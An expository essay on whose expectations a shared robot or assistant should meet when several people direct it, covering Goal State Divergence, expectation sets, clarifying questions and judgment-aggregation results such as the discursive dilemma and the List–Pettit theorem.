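# Whose expected outcome counts when several people direct one agent

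## One agent, several people, different expected outcomes

In robotics and computing, an agent is a machine or program that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out. Examples include a robot that tidies a kitchen and a software assistant that arranges a meeting. In many homes and workplaces, several people direct the same agent, and each expects a particular result. When their expectations differ, as they often do, at least one person won't get what they expected, because the agent can produce only one result.

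Two bodies of research are relevant to what the agent should do in such a case. Automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions, offers an exact way to describe and compare results. The theory of judgment aggregation, which draws on law, economics and philosophy, deals with how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers into one consistent set.

The question is now a practical one. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company pursuing home cleaning with humanoid robots, in the cluttered and unpredictable rooms where earlier automation struggled. Many of those homes will have more than one occupant. Software assistants in offices also serve several people, although developers still train most of them on conversations with a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language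 Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks with several users and found that nearly all of them carried out instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent. Each user in those tests had an authority level, and a higher-ranking request overrode a lower-ranking one, so there was a right answer to score against. Yang and colleagues call that hierarchy a parameter of the test and do not recommend it for real use. It would not help an agent choose between the requests of three friends who share a flat, because none of them outranks the others.

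### Principals and stakeholders

A principal is a person or body whose instructions the agent should act on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the word in this sense and distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should only weigh. If someone asks Claude to translate a conversation, that person is a principal and the other speaker is not, though Claude should still treat the other speaker honestly and considerately.

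A stakeholder is anyone the agent's actions affect, whether or not that person is allowed to instruct it. For example, a guest who leaves a letter in the kitchen has a stake in where the cleaning robot puts it, even if the robot doesn't take orders from guests.

Much writing on agents assumes a single principal. A working definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), for example, begins with a system that receives its goal "from a human principal". Papers that allow for several principals often give each one a separate agent. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for coordinating agents in which Alice and Bob each have their own, and neither has authority over the other's. If the two agents disagree, Alice and Bob must reach an agreement, apply a policy they settled beforehand or go to an arbiter. The owners of a shared robot also lack a final authority, but they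 have no separate agents to represent them, so one machine has to act for both sides of a disagreement.

### End states, fluents and reachable states

An end state is the state of the world when the agent has finished its task. Planning researchers describe a state using fluents, which are single statements about the world whose truth can change over time, such as "the papers are in the recycling bin" or "the table is empty". In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) treat a state as the set of fluents that are true in it, so three fluents allow eight states and twenty allow more than a million.

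An instruction specifies very few of these fluents. Sikes and colleagues treat a goal as a partial description of a state, so any end state that fits the description counts as success. "The table is empty" is true whether the papers went into the bin, into a drawer or onto the floor. The person giving the instruction fills in the rest from what they believe about the robot and the room, usually without noticing.

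Sikes and colleagues illustrate the danger with a greenhouse example. A person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail. The robot follows the most efficient plan available and uses a nearby hose. Water hits the hot lamps, the glass shatters, and sparks set the plants alight. The robot has followed the instruction, since it did water the plants. The person had never considered this end state because they did not know the robot could use a hose.

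The opposite mistake is to expect an end state that is not reachable, meaning that the agent cannot bring it about given its abilities and the facts. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a robot with buttons that lead to different places. A person wants the robot to reach one place and keep out of another, and sets its reward (the score it tries to maximise) according to which button they believe leads where. If the buttons actually work the other way round, every reward that would produce the right behavior under the person's beliefs makes the real robot behave wrongly. The paper recommends that a robot meet people's expectations where it can and recognise when it cannot. With several people, each expected end state may be reachable on its own even though no reachable state matches them all.

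### What a person predicts, wants and is entitled to

"Expected" can mean either required or predicted. A parent who tells a teenager "I expect you home by ten" may be fairly sure they will come home at midnight.

Medical researchers have had to deal with this ambiguity because patients' satisfaction depends partly on what they expected. Geurts, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Patient expectations for management of chronic non‐cancer pain*, reviewed 23 studies and complained that readers often have to guess whether a study means hopes or predictions. They distinguish predicted expectations (what people believe will happen), ideal expectations (what they hope for) and normative expectations (what ought to happen or what a person has a right to). Patients' expected pain relief was 81 to 93 percent when expressed as an ideal, but 44 to 64 percent when expressed as a prediction. A treatment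 that removed 65 percent of the pain would therefore exceed what patients predicted but fall short of what they hoped for.

The three can differ just as easily when the agent is a robot. Suppose a tenant pays for a weekly robot cleaning service whose contract covers the kitchen worktops and the floor. For the past month, the robot has wiped the worktops but skipped the floor.

- The tenant predicts clean worktops and a dirty floor.
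- The tenant is entitled to clean worktops and a clean floor.
- The tenant wants both of these and a clean oven as well.

This week the robot again wipes the worktops and does nothing else. The result matches the prediction exactly, but differs from the entitlement by one fluent and from the wish by two.

In the strict sense, a person's expected end state is the one they predict, and their divergence is the difference between that and the end state the agent brings about. It makes sense to start from predictions because people act on them. Someone who predicts that a robot will leave the table alone will leave a passport on it. The greenhouse caught fire because of a wrong prediction, and knowing what the person wanted would not have revealed the mistake. But the tenant's case shows a drawback of using predictions. If a robot reliably does poor work, everyone learns to predict poor work,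 and the divergence falls to zero. If the robot cleaned the oven one day as a welcome surprise, the divergence would rise.

Entitlements do not change with what people predict in this way. Anthropic lists several things that Claude should do for users by default, whatever the operator (the business that has built a product on Claude) instructs, such as telling them what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. Users are owed this even if they have never heard of the rule and so do not predict the behavior.

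One person can also hold several kinds of expectation at once. *The Good, The Bad, and the Minimum Tolerable* found this in interviews about institutional food, where people's expectations included ideal, deserved, predictive and minimum tolerable ones. If a robot asked its owners "what do you expect?", one could give a forecast and another a minimum standard, and the robot would be comparing answers to different questions.

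### The papers on the table

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat and a home robot, and all three may instruct it. One evening they tell it to clear the table, on which some papers lie. Whether the papers should go depends on two things:

- *p*: the papers are finished with, meaning that nobody needs them any more.
- *q*: the instruction covers papers, and not only plates and cups.

Let *r* be the outcome that the papers end up in the recycling bin. All three housemates accept that *r* should happen if and only if *p* and *q* both hold, but they disagree about whether *p* and *q* hold.

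| | *p*: the papers are finished with | *q*: the instruction covers papers | *r*: the papers end in the recycling bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |

Each row is a judgment set, one person's yes-or-no answers to a list of connected propositions. The term comes from judgment aggregation theory, which List (2009) surveys in *The theory of judgment aggregation*. List's first example, a court of three judges in a contract case, has the same pattern of answers, which is known to cause problems for majority voting. List notes that accepting a proposition can mean believing it or desiring it, and that belief is the standard reading. On that reading, the last column holds predictions. Each housemate thinks they know the right answers to *p* and *q*, assumes the robot will get them right, and predicts the outcome that follows.

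Everyone in the flat is being reasonable, because every row is consistent with the rule that connects *r* to *p* and *q*. Ben and Chloe predict the same outcome, although each rejects the other's reason for it.

### Facts, meanings and wishes

Chloe disagrees with the other two about a fact, whether anybody still needs the papers. Looking through the pile or asking whoever left it there would probably settle *p*. People can also be wrong about the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) lists four such errors: a person may wrongly think that the robot knows about a kind of object, that it has detected a particular object in the room, that it can perform a kind of action, or that it can perform that action here and now. A housemate who believed that the robot could tell a tax form from a flyer would predict an end state that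 the robot might be unable to reach.

Ben's quarrel is about what the housemates meant by "clear the table", so searching the table won't settle *q*. They may have meant different things, or nothing definite. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, trace much of the friction between people and robots to people's unstated expectations. One common expectation they list is that whatever is not forbidden is allowed, though they warn that this may not hold outside Western populations. Someone who relies on this principle will take silence about papers as permission to bin them, while someone who doesn't will take it as a reason to leave them where they are.

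Anthropic treats a similar case as an apparent conflict rather than a genuine one. An operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user then writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or may really have wanted English. Claude should work out which is more plausible and, if the context doesn't help, might answer formally in both languages. This is possible because a reply can contain two languages, but no such compromise is available for the papers, which can't be both in the bin and on the table.

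People can agree fully on *p* and *q* and still want different things. Ben could accept that the papers are finished with and that the instruction covers them, and still want to keep them because he likes the drawings on the back. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) collects 8,707 household scenes built around choices of this type, where several actions are sensible and each favors a different value. In one scene, a robot is sorting the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. The robot could keep clearing or give her time, and no further fact about the boxes makes either choice correct. Han and colleagues tested ten models that robots use for planning. When a prompt told a model to prioritize a value that went against its default preferences, it chose the wrong action 80 percent of the time on average.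 Language models invented the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, so the figure is better evidence about the planners than about real households. Still, it suggests that a robot may fail to act on a wish even after someone has stated it.

Evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, and a clearer instruction can settle one about what an instruction means, at least for next time. When people want different things, someone has to give way or the group needs a rule for deciding.

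### Four choices

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers face three decisions if an AI system is to take its ethics from the combined views of a society. He calls them standing, measurement and aggregation. The same decisions arise for three people and a table, along with a fourth.

Standing is the question of whose expectations count. The robot might consider only the person who spoke last, all three housemates, or the housemates and the guest whose letter is in the pile. Leaving people out has consequences even when nobody intends it. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its occupants, so everyone else affected by the extra pollution has no say.

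Baum uses "measurement" to mean the procedure for finding out each person's views. For a shared robot, this includes deciding whether the expectations are predictions, wishes or entitlements, and whether they concern only the outcome or also the reasons for it. If the robot asks only about *r*, Ben and Chloe give identical answers, and the robot doesn't learn how they differ.

The answers then have to be combined. Baum argues that designers must settle all three of his matters at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for working out who counts, and how, already depends on how somebody set it up. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) make a related point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*: a designer who combines people's views still makes moral commitments, but in a different place, often one that is hard to see. A robot that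 counts votes among housemates reflects a view about fairness just as much as a robot that obeys whoever pays the rent.

The remaining choice is whether to take the expectations as fixed or try to change them. The robot could ask Chloe what she still needs from the pile before it touches anything, or the housemates could put a tray by the door for papers they want to keep. In the greenhouse, somebody could have moved the hose out of reach and put the pail closer.

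## Measuring the gap for one person

Moving the greenhouse hose helps only if it brings the end state closer to what the person expected, and checking this requires measuring the distance between the two. Sikes and colleagues proposed a measure called Goal State Divergence in 2024. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) published it in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. The measure compares the end state a robot brings about with the one a single person expected, and identifies the facts on which they differ.

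### Counting the facts that differ

Because a state is the set of fluents that are true in it, two states differ wherever a fluent is true in one and false in the other. Mathematicians call the set of all such fluents the symmetric difference and write it with the symbol Δ:

divergence = (expected end state) Δ (actual end state)

Sikes and colleagues describe the greenhouse fire in words and don't list its fluents, but a simple version could look like this:

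- Expected end state: the plants are watered, the lamps are intact.
- Actual end state: the plants are watered, the lamps are wet, there is a fire.

"The plants are watered" is true in both states, so it doesn't add to the divergence. "The lamps are intact" is true only in the expected state, while "the lamps are wet" and "there is a fire" are true only in the actual one. These three differences give a divergence of 3. Any fluent missing from a state is false there, so the person's expected end state includes no fire even though the person never thought about one.

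Divergence depends only on the end state, so it is the same for two robots that finish in the same state, even if one of them dragged a muddy hose across a carpet and then cleaned up. If the route matters, a designer can add a fluent such as "the robot has crossed the carpet", which stays true once it becomes true. Sikes and colleagues use this method to answer the objection that what happens along the way can matter as much for safety as the end state.

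### The robot's model and the person's model

A planning model consists of a starting state, a list of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects that make some fluents true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds.

Goal State Divergence uses two such models. The robot's model describes what the robot can do and where things are, and the person's model describes what the person believes about these matters. Both contain the same goal and the same list of fluents, but their actions and starting states can differ. The person's model of the greenhouse robot has no action for using a hose, so every plan in it uses the pail. The robot's model includes that action, and its optimal plan uses the hose. Both plans water the plants, but they lead to very different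 end states because the goal specifies only that the plants be watered.

The assumption of a shared goal matters here because Ben disagrees with Ana and Chloe about whether the goal, "clear the table", covers papers. The measure applies to Ben only if we narrow the goal to something nobody disputes, such as "the plates and cups are off the table". Where the papers end up is then one of the many facts outside the goal. Ana expects them to go in the bin, and Ben and Chloe expect them to stay where they are.

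### Why the exact value is often unknown

Computing the divergence requires knowing both the person's model and the plan they have in mind. It may be possible to learn the model, since researchers have methods for finding out what people believe about a robot, and someone who has worked with an earlier version of the greenhouse robot will probably expect the new one to have the same abilities.

The plan is harder to find out because many plans can achieve the same goal. The person might picture the robot putting the pail back on its shelf afterwards, or leaving it on the bench. Even a robot that knew the right plan might be unable to carry it out, and there may be no plan that works in both models.

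Sikes and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound on the true divergence. The upper bound is the largest divergence between any end state the person's model allows and any end state the robot's model allows, considering only plans that achieve the goal. The lower bound is the smallest such divergence. If the upper bound is zero, the robot is certain to match the person's expectation.

Suppose the greenhouse has a fifth fluent, "the pail is on its shelf", which is true at the start. The person can imagine two plans and the robot has three. Each cell below gives the number of fluents on which the two end states differ.

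| | Robot uses the pail and puts it back | Robot uses the pail and leaves it out | Robot uses the hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person expects the pail to go back | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Person expects the pail to stay out | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 4. If the person expected the pail to go back and the robot used the hose, the true value is 3.

Sikes's (2025) master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (the same title as the conference paper), also describes the divergence as approximately the upper bound minus the lower bound. This difference indicates how uncertain the estimate is, but it doesn't estimate the divergence itself. If both bounds were 3, the difference would be 0, but the divergence would have to be 3.

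### How a planner computes the bounds

Real problems have far too many plans to list in a table. Sikes and colleagues find the bounds by giving ordinary planning software one large problem that contains both models. Every fluent appears in two copies, one for the person's model and one for the robot's. A solution has three stages:

1. A plan in the person's model achieves the goal.
2. A plan in the robot's model achieves the same goal.
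3. A series of checks compares the two copies of every fluent. Each check has a price, which depends on whether the copies agree.

The software looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. For the lower bound, disagreement carries a large penalty and agreement carries none, so the solution pairs two plans whose end states are as similar as possible. For the upper bound, the penalties are reversed, so the solution pairs the plans whose end states differ most. In both cases, the bound is the number of disagreements in the solution.

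Ordinary actions cost 1 each, so a check must cost more than a shorter plan could ever save. Sikes and colleagues set the cost above 2 raised to the total number of fluents in both copies. The greenhouse has five fluents, or ten across both copies, so a check must cost more than 1,024. The search for the upper bound can then assign a cost of 1,025 to each agreement. If the person expects the pail to stay out and the robot uses the hose, the end states agree only that the plants are watered, and the checks cost 1,025. Every other pair agrees on at least two fluents, so its checks cost at least 2,050. The software therefore picks the first pair and reports four disagreements, as in the table.

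### Why the upper bound can be loose

The bounds cover every plan that achieves the goal, including plans nobody would expect a sensible robot to follow. Sikes's example is a robot that turns ten full circles before it waters the flowers. A more serious problem is that the robot can always fetch the hose, however far away it is. Moving the hose to the other end of the greenhouse might make the robot very unlikely to use it, but the upper bound would stay at 4. Only removing the hose or locking it away would lower the bound.

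An appendix to the thesis proposes considering fewer plans as a remedy. For the robot, one can keep only the lowest-cost plans, since those are the ones it will follow. For the person, Sikes borrows the assumption, common in research on human decisions, that people are less likely to have a plan in mind the more it costs. The probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−βc), where c is its cost and β describes how strongly the person favors low-cost plans. If β is zero, all plans are equally likely. One can ignore any plan whose probability falls below a chosen threshold.

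In the greenhouse, if the hose plan is the robot's lowest-cost plan and the person might have either pail plan in mind, only the last column of the table remains. The bounds narrow from 0 and 4 to 3 and 4, which is a much more useful warning. But they are no longer guaranteed, because the true divergence may lie outside them if the person was thinking of a plan that fell below the threshold.

### Expectation sets

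People tend to have a few firm expectations about the end state and no view on the rest. *Expectation Alignment* represents these expectations as a list of conditions, which it calls an expectation set. Its robots act in settings where the results of actions can be uncertain, and they follow a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The person directs the robot by choosing a reward function, which scores each action in each state.

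Each expectation consists of a group of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. Together they set a limit on how often the robot visits those states, with later visits counting for less than earlier ones. "Never enter the storeroom" becomes a visiting frequency equal to 0, and "reach the plants" becomes a frequency greater than 0. The paper then defines three terms:

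- A reward function is human-sufficient if, in the person's model, every policy they think the robot might choose meets all their expectations.
- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one of the best policies for it breaks at least one expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the robot's model.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The proof uses the robot whose two buttons the person has mixed up. If they think the left button is the safe one, any reward function they accept must make pressing it a best choice. Pressing it is then also a best choice for the real robot, and doing so puts the robot in the unsafe place.

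The proof depends on the person being able to reward only the pressing of a button, because rewards attach to actions and the robot can do nothing further once it has arrived. If the person could reward being in the safe place, the robot would press the right-hand button and everyone would be satisfied. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, but it still gives a good reason to measure the gap in terms of outcomes. Ending up in the safe place means the same thing in both models, while pressing the left button has a different result in each.

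Counting broken expectations is an alternative to counting fluents. *Expectation Alignment* uses this count in simulated grid worlds to compare its method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier technique that works out a single reward and follows it. On the largest obstacle course, inverse reward design broke six expectations on average, while the new method broke none but had to ask the simulated person about 12 questions. This count ignores a misplaced pail unless the person had an expectation about it. But someone who never imagined a fire may have no expectation about fires either, so the count would miss a fire that comparing complete end states would catch.

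### A misplaced pail counts as much as a fire

The simplest objection to Goal State Divergence is that it counts every fluent equally. Sikes gives a watering pail left in an unexpected spot as an example of a very small divergence, and acknowledges that in real settings some fluents contribute more to danger than others. Equal weighting can even rank a worse outcome above a better one. A robot that waters the plants safely but misplaces the pail, a stool, a pair of gloves and a bag of compost has a divergence of 4. The robot that burns down the greenhouse has a divergence of 3, so choosing the outcome with the lower divergence would mean choosing the fire.

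The natural solution is to weight each fluent by how much is at stake. The divergence is then the sum of the weights of the fluents that differ. If the fire has a weight of 100 and everything else has a weight of 1, the fire case scores 102 and the untidy robot case still scores 4. The planning method needs little change, since the penalty for each check can rise with the weight of its fluent.

Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and can't derive them from predictions. A person may be equally sure that there will be no fire and that the pail will be on its shelf, but would mind being wrong about the fire more. A weighted measure therefore already depends on what people want.

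### One fact, several fluents

The count also depends on how a designer describes the world. Suppose the robot puts the papers from the housemates' table in the recycling bin. If the only relevant fluent is "the papers are in the recycling bin", Chloe's divergence is 1. If the designer has also included "the papers are on the table" and "the table is empty", her divergence is 3, even though she has lost the same papers.

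Designers may have good reasons for such extra fluents. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) suggest adding a fluent that is true exactly when another one is false, so that a goal can include the absence of something harmful. In the greenhouse, adding "there is no fire" to "there is a fire" would count the fire twice in the divergence. If every fluent had an opposite like this, all divergences would double and their order would stay the same, but the order can change when some facts have more fluents than others.

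This problem doesn't affect a divergence of zero, because two end states that match on all the original fluents also match on any new fluent that merely restates them. So the measure reliably shows whether the robot did exactly what the person expected, but it is much less reliable at showing how far off the robot was. To compare nonzero gaps, the designer should avoid fluents that follow from other fluents, or split a single weight among fluents that describe the same fact.

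### When a person expects failure

A robot can get a perfect score of zero by doing badly in the way somebody expected, like the cleaning robot whose tenant has learned to expect a dirty floor. The published measure partly prevents this by considering only plans that achieve the stated goal. If the tenant told the robot to clean the worktops and the floor, a plan that leaves the floor dirty can't serve as the expected plan, so the robot doesn't score zero. But the measure leaves out what the tenant actually predicts, which is awkward because it is supposed to measure expectations.

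The defense fails for anything the goal leaves out. If the instruction mentioned only the worktops, the dirty floor is another fact the tenant predicted correctly, so the divergence is zero.

One reply is to record both what the person predicts and what they want, and to report the gap between the result and each. When the robot wipes only the worktops, the tenant's gap is 0 from the prediction and 2 from the wish. If it cleaned everything, the gaps would be 2 and 0. Reporting both shows whether a robot has matched high expectations or low ones, and still records surprises, which can be dangerous even when the result is good.

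### Finding out which expected facts matter

Mechergui and Sreedharan combine predictions and wishes in a different way. They assume that the end state a person expects includes what the person really wants, and try to find out which part that is. In their example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea and describes a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, climbs to the good tea leaves at the top of the cupboard and makes the tea. In the expected end state, the tea is made, the leaves are good and the robot has used the ladder. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't reproduce all of this, but it may not need to, because the person probably doesn't care about the ladder.

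This amounts to giving each fluent a weight of 1 or 0. It also removes the penalty for welcome surprises, since the robot may make extra facts true as long as it achieves everything the person wants. But it doesn't help the tenant, who wants a clean floor and expects a dirty one. The clean floor isn't in the tenant's expected end state, so searching that state won't reveal it.

Asking "is that all you want?" won't reveal the missing wishes either. A person who asks for tea would never think to add that it should contain water. They could answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without it, so Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask about particular facts. To limit questions, the robot first checks whether it can achieve everything the person expects, and asks nothing if it can. On four of five test problems about delivering packages by truck, where the expected end state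 held 21 to 26 facts beyond the stated goal, the robot needed no questions. On the fifth it asked about 14. In problems about stacking blocks, it had to ask about nearly every fact.

People seem to prefer fewer questions. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues studied wishes that people leave unstated because they think any way of doing the task will fulfill them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum but doesn't mention wanting to pass through the city center, since every route they know goes that way. The robot takes the metro, and the tourist misses the sights. In a study with 54 participants, 68.5 percent would rather buy a robot that asked one well-chosen question than one that asked about everything, which in one scenario meant 22 questions.

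Language models cannot yet reliably replace asking a person what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the customer's checking account and triggers overdraft fees. To test whether models can detect such unstated wishes, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems and withheld part of the person's goal in each. They gave the models the plan the person had in mind and the differences between that person's beliefs and the facts. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model tested, identified exactly what was withheld in 56 percent of the problems about planetary rovers but only 15 percent of those about satellites.

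None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to, and asking had mixed results. Gemma-4-26B went from 13 to 42 percent of complete goals correct on the block-stacking problems, while Qwen fell from 52 to 37 percent on the rover problems and more often added wishes that the person didn't have. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave misleading answers, which may partly explain these results. All the models were fairly small and open, so the strongest commercial systems might do better.

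### More than one person

Goal State Divergence covers one person and one robot. Sikes leaves several people to future work, and notes only that a robot can reuse one model for a group whose members all believe the same things about the robot. Ana and Chloe don't meet that condition, because they disagree about whether anybody still needs the papers.

The obvious extension is to give each person their own model and calculate a separate divergence for each, though Sikes doesn't do this. If the only fluent in dispute is "the papers are in the recycling bin", binning the papers gives Ana a divergence of 0 and Ben and Chloe a divergence of 1 each. Leaving them on the table gives Ana a divergence of 1 and the other two 0.

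## Why majority voting on each fact can fail

Measuring a separate divergence for each of Ana, Ben and Chloe gives the robot three numbers, but it has only one table to clear. It could instead combine their expectations first and measure a single divergence. In propositionwise majority voting, the robot takes each fluent in turn, finds out what most people expect, and treats the resulting list as the group's expected end state. This method gives everyone an equal say, and a majority supports each answer, but the answers may be inconsistent with one another.

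### A cart on no ward

A hospital robot has to put away a supply cart, and three nurses each expect to find it on a different ward.

| | The cart is on ward A | The cart is on ward B | The cart is on ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Second nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Third nurse | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No |

For each ward, two of the three nurses answer no. The majority view is therefore that the cart is on none of the wards, even though all three nurses know it has to be on one. None of the nurses expects this end state, and the robot couldn't bring it about.

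The impossible answer comes closest to what the nurses expect. It differs from each nurse's expected end state by one fluent, for a total of 3 disagreements. If the robot leaves the cart on ward A, the result matches the first nurse's expectation but differs from each of the others by two fluents, for a total of 4. Majority voting on each fluent minimizes the total number of disagreements, but it doesn't check whether the answers together describe a possible world.

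The housemates' answers about the papers also go wrong when the robot counts them column by column.

| | *p*: the papers are finished with | *q*: the instruction covers papers | *r*: the papers end in the recycling bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana and Ben outvote Chloe on *p*, Ana and Chloe outvote Ben on *q*, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana on *r*. The group therefore holds that the papers are finished with, that the instruction covers them, and that they won't end up in the bin. But *r* follows from *p* and *q*, so the group contradicts itself even though none of its members does.

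Leaving the papers on the table is physically possible, unlike leaving the cart on no ward. But the robot couldn't justify it, since the group has accepted both reasons for binning them. The group's answers could also cause trouble later. If someone tells the robot next week to throw out whatever nobody needs, it will have to bin the papers after all because of the group's answer to *p*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a political party with a similar problem. In January the party promises lower taxes by majority vote, and in June it promises higher defense spending the same way. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier answers limit what it can consistently say.

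### From courts to other groups

Legal scholars found this pattern in courts with several judges. The standard example comes from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). A defendant owes damages if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach, just as Ana, Ben and Chloe divide over the papers. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach separately and then apply the law.

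Kornhauser and Sager call this conflict between the two ways of voting the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the term to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and the contract case to 1993, although many writers date the paradox to a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager. Mongin adds that the contract case is invented and simplified, because the real cases Kornhauser and Sager examined were too complicated to look strikingly paradoxical.

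The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) that the problem can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, not only courts applying legal doctrine. He therefore renamed it the discursive dilemma. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two unattractive options. It can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and overrule a majority on at least one question.

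Pettit's example is a company owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. In List and Pettit's version, the decision depends on three conditions: the danger is serious, the protection would work, and the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has the support of two workers. If the group reasoned from its majority views, it would give up the pay rise against the judgment of every member.

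Voting on each reason separately can also defeat a proposal that most people favor, when any one reason is enough to justify it. Pettit imagines the same workers considering a system for clocking in and out, which they would adopt if it raised productivity or if it reassured everyone that the others were doing their share. One worker accepts only the first reason, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each reason is rejected by two of the three workers, even though two of them favor the system. A robot could face this problem if its owners wanted it to wake them for either of two kinds of emergency and disagreed about which one was happening.

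Mongin stresses that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are slightly different problems. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of voting, so it needs a distinction between reasons and outcomes. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one list of answers, which can include the rule that connects them. The discursive dilemma is broader, so it also covers the nurses' cart, where there are three possible locations and no reasons.

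The same problem can arise when people disagree about order. Suppose Ana expects the robot to clean the kitchen, then the bathroom, then the hall. Ben expects bathroom, hall, kitchen, and Chloe expects hall, kitchen, bathroom. Majorities of two to one then expect the kitchen before the bathroom, the bathroom before the hall, and the hall before the kitchen, and no schedule can satisfy all three. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century while studying how voters rank candidates. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that Condorcet's paradox is a case of the discursive dilemma if we read each ranking as a set of judgments such as "x is better than y".

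A clash between reasons and outcomes doesn't always matter, though. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Jane want to go to a bistro, and Lisa wants ribs. Patricia and Lisa choose by food quality, while Jane chooses the bistro because it is close, although she agrees with Lisa that the ribs are better. If the friends voted on the reasons, they would decide to choose by quality, judge the ribs better, and all go for ribs. Kornhauser and Sager think this would be absurd and that the friends should go to the bistro. Each person has the final say about their own preferences, whereas a judgment about a contract or a safety measure can be wrong. So if the housemates were only telling the robot what they would like on their table, it could ignore their reasons. But their answers to *p* and *q* are judgments that could be mistaken,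 and the robot may need to rely on them again.

### The List–Pettit theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply the wrong method. List and Pettit proved that changing the method doesn't help unless the group gives up something else that majority voting offers. Their theorem applies to two or more people who judge at least *p*, *q* and "both *p* and *q*". For the housemates, *r* plays the part of "both *p* and *q*". List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, presents the theorem as a clash between four conditions:

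- Universal domain: the method works for any combination of judgment sets, as long as each person answers every question and is consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group also answers every question and is consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who gave which answers. If Ben and Chloe swapped theirs, the group's answers would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on people's answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

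Majority voting meets all of these conditions except consistency. The theorem is that no method meets all four.

Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives a short proof. Take an odd number of people, *n*, with *n* at least 3, and let their answers divide like this:

| Number of people | *p* | *q* | Both *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*n* − 1)/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
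| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| (*n* − 3)/2 | No | No | No |

The numbers in the left-hand column add up to *n*. Now count how many people accept each of three propositions:

- *p* has (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters.
- *q* has (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters.
- "Not both *p* and *q*" has 1 + 1 + (*n* − 3)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters.

Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people support it. The three propositions have equal support, so the group must accept all of them or reject all of them. If it accepts them all, it holds that *p* is true, that *q* is true and that they are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it rejects them all, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. It then holds that *p* and *q* are each false and that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

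With three people, the last row of the table is empty, and Ana, Ben and Chloe each fill one of the other rows. With five, two people accept both propositions, one accepts only *p*, one accepts only *q* and one accepts neither, so each of the three propositions has three supporters. If *n* is even, the group may split equally between *p* and its opposite, and it must then accept both or neither.

The proof rules out majority voting and every other method that treats all people alike and all propositions alike, including strange ones such as always siding with the minority.

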